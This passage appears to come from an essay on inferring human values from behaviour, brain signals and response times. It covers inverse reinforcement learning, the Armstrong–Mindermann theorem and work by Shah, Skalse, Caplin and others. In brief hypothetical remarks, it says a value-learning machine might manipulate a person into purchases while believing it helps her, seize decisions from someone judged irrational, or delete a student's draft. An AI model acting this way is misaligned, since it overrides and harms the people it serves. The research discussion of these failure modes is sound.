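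The reversal works on every pair of planner p and reward R, including the true one. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the same policy. Suppose she really does dread the result, so that waiting is worth 60 to her and testing 50, and she correctly chooses to wait. She would also wait if waiting were worth −60 and testing −50 and she always took the worse option. A machine that accepted this second explanation would persuade her to take the test, at a regret of 10.

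### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of the endless theories that fit their data, but simplicity gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object, and show that these pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be.

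Start with the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Add an instruction to apply p to R, and the program outputs the policy. Then add an instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, this means giving 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and attaching a rule that picks the highest number, which takes a loop and a comparison. The whole addition is a few lines long. It follows that

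K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, where K is complexity and c is the length of the added lines. If the simplest pair took a billion bits to write down, a degenerate pair would take at most a billion and perhaps a few hundred. The same reasoning shows that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, since each turns into the other by a double negation.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which each added step takes at most c bits, and they leave it to intuition how small c should be. In most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language hardly matters because enough data will outweigh a fixed difference of a few bits. Here, no amount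 of data can outweigh it, because the observer already knows the whole policy and all the pairs predict it equally well.

This makes "almost as simple" less decisive than it sounds. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit gap favours the shorter hypothesis by about a thousand to one. If we knew the true pair was shorter than its reversal, a gap that size would be enough to reject the reversal. The theorem limits the size of the gap but does not establish which pair is shorter.

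Changing the measure does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent pair still does well if the measure also counts running time, and that the other two do too if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

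### What remains a conjecture

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. This would not be a problem if an even simpler pair matched human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair matching those judgements is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

Their main reason is that describing people's errors takes a lot of information. In experiments on *anchoring*, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to include how much of each offer came from the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann add that behaviour alone does not contain the answers, because people judge the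 same behaviour differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Ten years earlier, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

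Parts of this argument are weak. The endorsed pair may well be complicated, but so is the policy, since a human brain produces it. If the shortest program for the behaviour works through something we would recognise as wants and reasoning, then the endorsed pair is also near the minimum, and may even be shorter than the degenerate pairs by the few lines they add. The long search doesn't prove much either, since physicists haven't finished their search and still rely on simplicity. Physics also allows degenerate theories, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

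Physicists can often ignore a bad theory when it predicts the same events as a good one. A machine meant to act on someone's values can't, because explanations that predict the same behaviour differ on what she wants.

Another, better argument for the conjecture is that a brain may not have a planner and a reward function as separate parts. If its shortest description consists of things such as habits, drives and memories, somebody has to decide which of these are the person's wants and which get in the way of them, and that decision is extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person only as a policy, so their theorems don't cover what an observer could learn by looking at the mechanism that produces it. They suggest in an appendix that looking inside an agent might help, provided we can tell what its parts mean.

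People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions determine which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

When someone sees an advertisement and buys the product, she may want it and be acting rationally, or the advertisement may have bypassed her judgement without changing what she wants. Both explanations fit every purchase she makes, so a machine without a normative assumption to choose between them could manipulate her into buying things and conclude that it was serving her well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that correctly identifying her as irrational is also dangerous, because a machine that only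 maximises her reward would then gain by taking decisions away from her.

### Assuming that people are rational apart from noise

The usual assumption in IRL, that people choose well apart from some random noise, is normative. It excludes the reversed pairs, in which a person usually takes the worse option. However, many human errors are not random. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A method that assumes random noise cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later.

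Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If a machine assumed that the student overvalues the near future, it might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues remark that it might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Even a tiny mistake about the planner can make the inferred rewards unreliable. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be within less than 0.5 of the true one, so in the worst case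 it may be as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

A man with a discount factor of 0.9 might be offered an operation that is worth −180 to him this year and 200 next year, while refusing is worth 1. To him the operation is worth −180 + 0.9 × 200 = 0 overall, so he refuses. An observer who assumes his discount factor is 0.91 calculates −180 + 0.91 × 200 = 2 and concludes that anyone with those values would accept. When the man refuses, this error of 0.01 leads the observer to rule out his actual values.

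Errors about the outcomes of actions have the same effect. Suppose someone walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to end directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the walker behaves the same way under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An observer who wrongly thinks the floor is dry may therefore infer the opposite of what the walker wants. Skalse and Abate show that any error of this kind removes the guarantee, even one about a single action in a single state.

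Even with the right planner, a slight error in the estimated choice frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. Under softmax choice, a woman who barely prefers waiting and one who barely prefers testing behave almost identically. Studying only people with large rewards would not solve this, because two options can be almost equal in value even when the rewards are large.

Skalse and Abate note that an observer can misjudge how noisy the choices are by any amount, since this only rescales the inferred rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) goes further for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Assuming that players' errors are noise, an observer who knows the overall size of the rewards can infer both the rewards and the amount of noise from the players' moves. This requires that play is not completely random and varies enough to separate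 the things the players care about. If the observer guesses the size wrong, the inferred relative importance of those things is still correct.

The bad results are about the worst case, and the man's operation is a rather unusual example because a large drawback and a large benefit almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as the true reward function is not among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 2021 experimental study confirmed that wrong models of the chooser can cause large errors, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves.

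That study, *Human irrationality* (2021), also shows that an observer can learn more about what someone wants from a person with a known bias than from a rational person. In its example, someone near a hole could try for either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which it is.

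### Learning the errors from data

Since nobody can list every human bias, a natural approach is to learn the planner along with the rewards. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation, using demonstrators that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or discounted the future inconsistently. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network served as the planner, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward a machine would collect by acting on the rewards each method inferred.

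| Method | Reward collected, average over all demonstrators | Moves of a perfect chooser predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume softmax noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

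The last row shows the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann in practice. The method that assumed nothing about rationality was the best at predicting what people would do, but it was the worst at finding out what they wanted and almost useless for that purpose. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have led to the wrong choice. This method scored 2.6 percent for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that the network had put everything it learned into the planner and that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrator.

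Both successful ways of learning the planner relied on a normative assumption. One started from the assumption that people are close to rational. The other used 7,000 tasks in which the researchers already knew what the demonstrator wanted. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but with real people someone has to decide what they wanted in each task. Both methods also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different problems. It is also not enough on its own to identify what a person wants, because someone who maximises R in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R in every task.

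The gains from learning were also smaller than the losses from using a neural network to plan. For a perfect chooser, an exact calculation that assumed perfect choice recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. The exact calculation did nearly as well for most of the noise-free biased demonstrators, probably because most of them still ended up at the best square. When an otherwise perfect chooser was noisy, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a middle way between learning everything and building in known biases.

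Some later methods try to learn much less than a whole planner. One, by Beliaev and colleagues, estimates a level of skill or noise for each demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), who describe this work in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, believe that fitting such a model tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is not what they ought to do.

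### Setting a limit on how wrong people are

Kim and colleagues propose that the observer assume an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, without making any claim about why people err. The observer then keeps every reward function under which that person's regret stays within the limit. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit, so adding people can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

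They prove that this can recover rewards that make the truly best behaviour optimal, even if none of the demonstrators comes close to it. Together, the demonstrators must expose every seriously wrong reward function, and the limits must be tight enough for the errors to show. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid where each demonstrator knew only one of 20 hidden shortcuts. They measured how far the truly best route fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards, with 0 as the ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that treats errors as noise, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

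A similar test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a fully correct solution above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75 percent after learning from all five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

A limit on regret is a weaker assumption than rationality, but it can still determine which explanations of the woman's waiting remain possible. Her regret from waiting is 0 if she dreads the result and 8 if she is pessimistic or short-sighted. A limit of 5 therefore leaves only dread, while a limit of 10 leaves all three explanations. The observer cannot work out the right limit from her behaviour, because calculating her regret requires knowing the rewards that the observer is trying to find.

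Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the method performs on other data. If performance means predicting behaviour, the experiment by Shah and colleagues is a clear warning against this approach. The method also needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions, which always include one that gives the same reward everywhere. It picks the one that most favours the demonstrators' behaviour over some baseline behaviour, which the observer has to assume is worse.

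The demonstrators in these tests also had different gaps in their knowledge, but people often share biases. If everyone overlooked the same shortcut, adding more people would do little to reveal its value.

### Using the connections between values

Another possibility is to use what we know about how a person's values fit together. de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is the value it has in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

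V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with regard to x if o occurs, minus that expected value if o does not occur, both calculated from the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 10 percent. The impact of vaccination on whether she has the flu is then 1. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, vaccination is worth 0.5 overall, so she gets it.

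These connections give an observer much more to check than a list of separate rewards would. If Miriam cares about the flu, she should care about other ways of avoiding it. An observer who knew her beliefs could notice a choice that did not fit and suspect a mistake. But the formula adds up values in proportion, so reversing every basic value reverses everything built on them. Miriam would then value the flu at 10, the discomfort of the injection at 0.5 and vaccination at −0.5. If she always chose what she valued least, she would still get vaccinated. All the connections would still hold, but the observer would have her values backwards.

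To exclude this, we have to assume that people mostly act according to what they value. De Font-Reaulx makes that assumption openly, since the method is not meant to resolve the ambiguity about planners. When a choice has several explanations, the method relies on prior information. For example, Ben may have taken a can of anchovies because he mistook it for tuna. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we can infer that he probably made a mistake.

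The method also leaves open what to do about a value that rests on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless. A complete map of the person's values and beliefs would show that the value depends on the false belief, but we would still have to decide whether to serve the value they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

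### Taking the assumptions from human writing

Few people who heard about the woman would wonder whether she was trying to make her life worse. Novels, advice columns and court rulings are full of such shared judgements about what someone wanted and where they went wrong. A language model trained on this material might supply the missing prior over planners without anyone having to write the assumptions down. Lang and Forré's untested proposal to model an evaluator's beliefs using the internal representations of large AI models relies on a similar hope.

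The theorems of Armstrong and Mindermann do not rule this out, but they show that it requires a normative assumption. Writing is behaviour too, and a planner that made people misdescribe their motives whenever they wrote would fit all the text ever written. Anyone who uses a language model in this way is therefore assuming that people's explanations of one another are roughly right. This is much more believable than perfect rationality.

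It would probably rule out the degenerate pairs and the reversed ones, which ordinary readers never consider. It would help less in choosing between dread, pessimism and short sight, since sensible people could disagree about which explains the woman's behaviour. If Americans and Indians explain the same act differently, a model trained on writing by both has to favour one explanation or report the disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, so a model that imitated people closely might also change its answer with the wording.

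A model that learns from people's everyday explanations of behaviour might miss the same biases they do. People are poor at noticing their own biases, and psychologists identified many of these only recently, so most everyday explanations leave them out. A model could be trained on the research on anchoring and still be unable to estimate how much anchoring affected one person's offer for a box of chocolates.

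de Font-Reaulx has a more general doubt about predicting values from data on large numbers of people. This works for recommending music, but many human situations are too personal to have close precedents, and new technologies and catastrophes have none. The objection has less force against a language model that can reason about unfamiliar cases than against a music recommender. Even so, the less a case resembles anything people have written about, the less their shared judgements can settle it.

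It would be hard to check whether such a model was right. Comparing its answers with human judgements would only measure agreement, and the humans might all be mistaken. A better test would use people whose wants we already knew, just as we know the rewards of the simulated demonstrators. For the woman at risk of Huntington disease, the closest substitute might be her own account, years later, of why she waited. But Armstrong and Mindermann expect people's assessments of their own rationality to vary with their history and how the question is presented, so her account would also need interpreting.

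## What a second signal can and cannot settle

A man faces two closed boxes and opens box A. He may want an apple and expect to find one there, or he may want a pear and expect a pear. Both explanations fit his choice equally well. The box holds an apple, and he smiles.

An observer can learn from the smile only with the help of a *signal model*, an assumed relation between a person's wants, beliefs and circumstances and the signal they give. Suppose people smile with probability 0.8 when they get what they want and 0.2 when they don't. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, then after the smile

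P(he wants an apple) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The smile is also evidence about his belief, because the explanation in which he wants an apple is also the one in which he expected to find it in box A.

But some people smile politely when they are disappointed and keep a straight face when they are pleased. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance this man is one of them, the smile had a probability of 0.5 under both explanations, so the odds stay even.

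Suppose an observer thinks a man is equally likely to want apples or pears, and is 90 percent sure that he smiles when pleased rather than when disappointed. After he smiles at one box of apples, the observer can be 74 percent sure that he wants apples. More smiles can raise this only to 90 percent, the observer's initial confidence in how he smiles. If he opens a hundred boxes of apples and smiles at about eighty, he may want apples and smile when pleased, or want pears and smile when disappointed. Filling the boxes with pears would not help, because he would smile at about twenty in either case.

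An empty box would help the observer tell the two men apart, because the man who smiles when disappointed would probably smile at it and the other man probably would not. But the observer has to assume that neither man was hoping for an empty box. This is an assumption about what the men value, and none of their choices or smiles can confirm it.

### Why extra data are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any reward function R fits any behaviour π if the planner p is unrestricted, extends to signals. Let the signal model g be a function that takes a reward function and returns the signals a person would give in every situation, and let σ be the signals the observer records. An explanation now has three parts, (p, g, R), and it fits if p(R) = π and g(R) = σ.

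Any reward function R fits everything the observer has seen when paired with the indifferent planner, which always returns π, and a signal model that always returns σ.

The reversed explanation survives as well. Define −g by −g(R) = g(−R), just as −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π and −g(−R) = g(R) = σ

so (−p, −g, −R) fits whenever (p, g, R) does. For the man with the boxes, the reversed explanation is that he dislikes apples, opens the box where he expects to find what he dislikes, and smiles when he is displeased.

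We reach the same conclusion if we count a smile as behaviour, because the policy then includes the smile and the results about simplicity also apply. Adding a pulse reading or a brain scan would not change this, since each new signal brings a new function that the observer can reverse along with the others.

Restricting g narrows the possibilities. The easiest case is a noiseless signal that depends only on how much a person values what they have just received. The readings are the same in every row of this table.

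| What the observer assumes about the signal | What unlimited readings leave open |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every reward function |
| It rises with reward | Every reward function that ranks the outcomes in the same order |
| It rises in a straight line with reward, at an unknown rate | The zero point and the unit |
| It is a known function that gives each reward a different reading | Nothing |

None of these assumptions is about the planner. If we knew that someone's smile grew with how much they valued an outcome, we could rank the outcomes without assuming that the person chooses well, and then use the ranking to find their mistakes. This is the main attraction of looking for values in feelings. But the signal model needs its own justification, and few bodily signals are as simple as the one in the table.

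### Defining rewards and beliefs by a brain signal

Many signals depend on what a person expected as well as on what they got. One is the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries messages between brain cells. Mirenowicz and Schultz reported in 1994 that these neurons fired when a thirsty monkey received fruit juice. Once the monkey had learned that a tone came before the juice, the neurons fired at the tone instead of at the juice, and their activity dropped if the juice did not come. Many neuroscientists concluded that dopamine signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between how rewarding an event is and how rewarding the animal expected it to be.

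Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, point out that the reward prediction error hypothesis links dopamine to two things nobody can observe, reward and expectation. Researchers usually assume that reward is proportional to money or juice and that expectations follow a particular learning rule. If a test then fails, either the hypothesis or one of these assumptions may be wrong. A successful test may also prove little. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, prediction errors and plain rewards rose and fell almost together, so a brain area that tracked either one would have passed the test.

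They ask instead whether *any* rewards and expectations would make the signal a prediction error. Write δ(z, q) for the response when a person receives prize z from lottery q. The signal counts as a prediction error if some function r gives each prize and each lottery a number such that

δ(z, q) = E(r(z), r(q))

where E rises with the reward of the prize, falls with the predicted reward of the lottery, and takes the same value whenever the two are equal. Any signal of this kind must satisfy three axioms:

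- If one prize brings a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it also does so for every other lottery that offers both.
- If a prize brings a larger response from one lottery than from another, so does any other prize that both lotteries offer.
- All prizes bring the same response when the person was certain to get them.

With only two prizes, any signal that satisfies the axioms is a prediction error in this sense. With three or more, the signal must also meet further conditions. Since Samuelson, economists have treated utility similarly, as whatever numbers a person's choices would maximise, if the choices are consistent enough for such numbers to exist.

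The table shows how four possible signals would respond to lotteries in which a person wins or loses $5. For simplicity, reward is in dollars and surprise is one minus the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Prediction error | Surprise | Reward alone | Reversed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, at a 25% chance of winning | 7.5 | 0.75 | 5 | −7.5 |
| Lose, at a 25% chance of winning | −2.5 | 0.25 | −5 | 2.5 |
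| Win, at a 75% chance of winning | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Lose, at a 75% chance of winning | −7.5 | 0.75 | −5 | 7.5 |
| Certain win | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Certain loss | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

If dopamine signalled surprise, it would violate the axiom about prizes, because the response would be larger for winning when the chance of winning is 25 percent and larger for losing when that chance is 75 percent. If it signalled reward alone, it would violate the axiom about certainty. Testing the axioms can therefore rule out these two rival theories of dopamine without anyone deciding how much $5 is worth to a person.

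The three axioms cannot rule out the reversed explanation in the last column. A signal that rises when things turn out worse than expected satisfies all three, and an observer who took it for a reward prediction error would conclude that the person wanted to lose money. We can exclude this reading only by assuming that the response rises with reward.

### What the experiment found

*Measuring Beliefs and Rewards* (Caplin, Dean and colleagues, 2010) tested the axioms on people. The researchers could not measure dopamine directly, so they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to record activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area rich in dopamine receptors. Caplin's slides, *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (2010), describe the design. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers dropped two who moved too much in the scanner. Each lottery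 offered a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent chance of winning $5, and otherwise the participant lost $5. On each trial, the researchers offered a participant one of these lotteries and a decoy. They then estimated the average response to each possible combination of prize and lottery.

The axioms held. The published paper also contains evidence of separate signals for positive and negative prediction errors, and Caplin notes in his slides that what looks like one signal may combine two that differ in size and timing.

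This is a success for a restricted signal model, but it shows very little about what any participant valued. The researchers treated all the data as if they came from one person. Even for that imaginary person, the axioms fix only the order of the rewards, which with two prizes means ranking a gain of $5 above a loss of $5. Caplin calls the resulting rewards "sensible", presumably because people were already known to prefer winning money. He leaves open whether these are "rewards" and "beliefs" in the ordinary sense.

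Wants and expectations also remain hard to tell apart. Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, note that a large response shows that a reward was highly valued, unexpected, or both. The racing heart of the woman at risk of Huntington disease was ambiguous in the same way. Bucher and colleagues separate the two by comparing lotteries with identical prizes, so that any difference in how a person values them must come from beliefs. In a behavioural pilot with 55 people, valuations of such lotteries closely followed the chance of winning. The brain-imaging part was still under way when they described the project in 2022. This method could not work for the woman, because it would require several versions of her life with the same outcomes but different odds.

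It is also unclear how far the brain signal can be trusted. In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity inside the nucleus accumbens of epilepsy patients and did not find a unified reward prediction error. Rutledge was also one of the researchers on the fMRI experiment. The two methods measure different things, so the results may be compatible, but the later result makes it harder to treat the scans as a direct reading of dopamine.

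In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) inferred how much two monkeys valued different amounts of reward from their choices between gambles. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, and their dopamine responses followed the value curve inferred from their choices. The reward that dopamine tracks therefore seems close to the value that guides choice. This agreement can't rule out the reversed explanation, because that explanation flips both measures together, and it doesn't show whether the choices were good for the monkeys.

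Some economists deny that such data are useful to them, but the case against the data is weak when the aim is to help someone. *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) discusses an argument by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that if two models predict different choices, choices can distinguish between them, and if they predict the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which is true. But dread and short-sightedness can both lead someone to refuse a test, and the refusal is a mistake only if it comes from short-sightedness.

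Caplin and Dean give an example of a second signal that doesn't require a brain scanner. Someone who picks x over y from one menu and y over x from another may have changed their mind, or may not have noticed x the second time, and their final choices cannot show which. The experimenter can instead ask people to mark their favourite option so far, and tell them that the experiment will record whichever option is marked at a random moment. A person who switches from y to x must know about both, so the switch reveals a preference. If the switches never form a cycle, they are consistent with someone who has fixed preferences and is still looking through the menu. The method assumes that people always mark the best option they have found, but it can distinguish failing to notice an option from preferring another.

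### What slow choices reveal

Response times are much easier to record than brain activity, and they can help when choices are inconsistent. Suppose someone picks an apple over a pear on 60 occasions out of 100. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) explains why this doesn't establish that they prefer apples. In the usual economic models of inconsistent choice, the difference in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and the underlying preference is the average difference. The 60 percent shows only how often the person valued the apple more. If they usually value the apple slightly more but sometimes value the pear much more, they may value the pear more on average.

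Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a person whose taste for risk varies chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. They take the certain amount 60 percent of the time. Yet the gamble is worth about 0.05 more to them on average, because they like it very much when they choose it. An analyst who assumed that the noise was symmetrical would wrongly conclude that they prefer the certain amount.

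The remedy is to assume that people decide faster when the options are further apart in value. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as different as comparing two numbers and choosing a favourite colour. Let s be the share of choices that go to x, and let F_x(t) be the proportion of those choices that take no longer than t. If

s F_x(t) ≥ (1 − s) F_y(t) for every t

then the person prefers x to y or is indifferent. The condition means that, whatever time limit we set, the person picks x within it at least as often as y. Since quick choices come from large differences in value, differences above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y, and the average therefore can't favour y. Nobody has to know the shape of the noise, or exactly how speed depends on the difference.

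In the gamble example, neither option passes the test. The certain amount is chosen more often when there is no time limit, but the very fastest choices are all for the gamble. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than giving a wrong answer.

Response times show how much two options differ in value to a person, but not which one the person values more. Someone who always chose the worse option would take just as long as someone who always chose the better one. To rule this out, we must also assume that people choose whichever option is worth more to them at the moment of choice.

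Stronger assumptions about how people decide give more precise answers. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence builds up unsteadily until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The average speed of the build-up, v, is the difference in value between them, and the height of the threshold, a, represents the person's caution. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to softmax choice, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes. With the times,

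v / a = average choice / average decision time

where a choice of x counts as 1 and a choice of y as −1.

Suppose two people both pick x 88 percent of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other 3.05. From their choices alone, we can work out only the product of v and a, which is 1 for both. The times show that v = 1 and a = 1 for the quick person, and v = 0.5 and a = 2 for the slow one, so the quick person has twice as strong a preference and is half as cautious. This partly separates strong preferences from consistent choosing, which softmax choices alone cannot do. The separation is incomplete because the model sets the noise in the evidence to 1 for everyone. Doubling the noise along with v and a would change neither the choices nor the times.

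Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this relation to learn people's preferences from a limited number of questions. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made it easier to find a person's favourite option. Response times help most when preferences are strong. For example, a shopper who skips nearly every product reveals little by skipping one more, but may skip a disliked product faster than a tolerable one.

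*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the anonymous raters whose judgements companies use to train language models. Suppose two raters mildly prefer answer x, with v = 1, and a third strongly prefers y, with v = −3. If a = 1 for all three, x wins about 59 percent of the comparisons even though the average preference favours y. The third rater decides in less than half the time the others take, which the choices alone do not show. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by a suitable function of its response time recovers the average preference, even if each rater makes only one choice. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, their method did as well as one that was given the threshold in advance, while a method that used only choices stayed biased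 however much data it had.

The proof assumes that all raters are equally cautious. If they aren't, a hasty rater with mild preferences looks like a careful rater with strong ones and has too much influence on the average. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, but that comparison depends on assuming equal caution and equal noise.

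*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a method for inferring rewards that small errors in the model of response times do not bias. Large errors are harder to handle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses and biases complicate the relation between speed and preference, and these are the cases in which an observer most needs help. For example, a quick refusal might come from a strong preference or from a habit.

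In principle, the woman's response time could help to explain why she puts off her test. She values waiting more than testing by 10 if she dreads the result, by 6.4 if she is pessimistic and by only 1 if she is short-sighted. People tend to choose more slowly when the options are close in value, so a slow refusal would suggest that she is short-sighted. But this works only if we already know how large her rewards are. A short-sighted woman with rewards ten times as large would refuse just as quickly as one who dreads the result.

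### Looking inside the chooser

All these methods infer hidden values from outward measurements. Armstrong and Mindermann consider what we could learn by looking at the decision process itself. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She can call, in which case the better hand takes the money, or she can fold. She may want to win the money, or she may have exactly the opposite aim for this hand, which is to let Bob win a large sum because she is attracted to him and hopes to flatter him.

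If Alice calls because she wants the money, she must have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she calls because she wants Bob to win it, she must have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. As with the boxes, either want can explain the same choice when paired with a different belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each case. The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can tell which one describes an Alice who wants money.

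However, a reader of the programs relies on the variable names. Both programs store a number under a name that means "probability of winning". If the number in the money program were really Bob's chance of winning, the same line of code would make Alice call when she expected to lose, and she would be the one who wanted Bob. Working out what internal symbols stand for is called the *symbol grounding* problem, and it is harder for a brain, where nothing is labelled.

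An experimenter could make some progress by dealing Alice better and worse cards and watching a candidate signal in her brain. If it rose with the strength of her hand, it would probably represent her chance of winning. But Alice also has some idea of what Bob wants, so if the experimenter found a positive evaluation of Bob's winning, he would need to know whether it was her own or the one she attributed to Bob. And a gambler who longed to quit might have the same decision rule as one who simply wanted money, so we can treat the rule as a guide to a gambler's values only if we assume that it serves those values.

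Caplin and Dean's axioms help with part of this, because they identify a signal by how it behaves rather than by its name. But an observer still needs an outcome that people clearly want to tell which direction of the signal is good. A gain of $5 works well enough in a laboratory, but in Alice's case the observer would first have to know whether she wanted to win.

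## Inferring wants and beliefs from emotional expressions

If we could watch Alice's face as Bob showed his cards, we might find out whether she wanted to win. This idea comes from *appraisal theory*, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event. Versions of the theory differ on which evaluations matter, but most include whether the person wanted the outcome, whether they expected it and who caused it. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) gives the example of anger, which people are likely to feel when something blocks their goals, someone else is responsible and the situation seems unfair.

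An observer who knows how evaluations lead to emotions can reason backwards from an emotion. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, imagine a student, Amy, who looks disappointed after hearing from two colleges. A friend who knows which college she prefers can infer that it rejected her, while one who knows only the results can infer which she preferred. This is called *reverse appraisal*, and according to *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, it requires a model of how likely each emotion is for every combination of outcome, belief and desire. That is a signal model in which both the belief and the desire are unknown.

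### What people can tell from Grace's face

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested how well people do this. In their first story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Suppose John turns out to be dead. If Grace looks pleased whenever things go her way, her face should change as follows.

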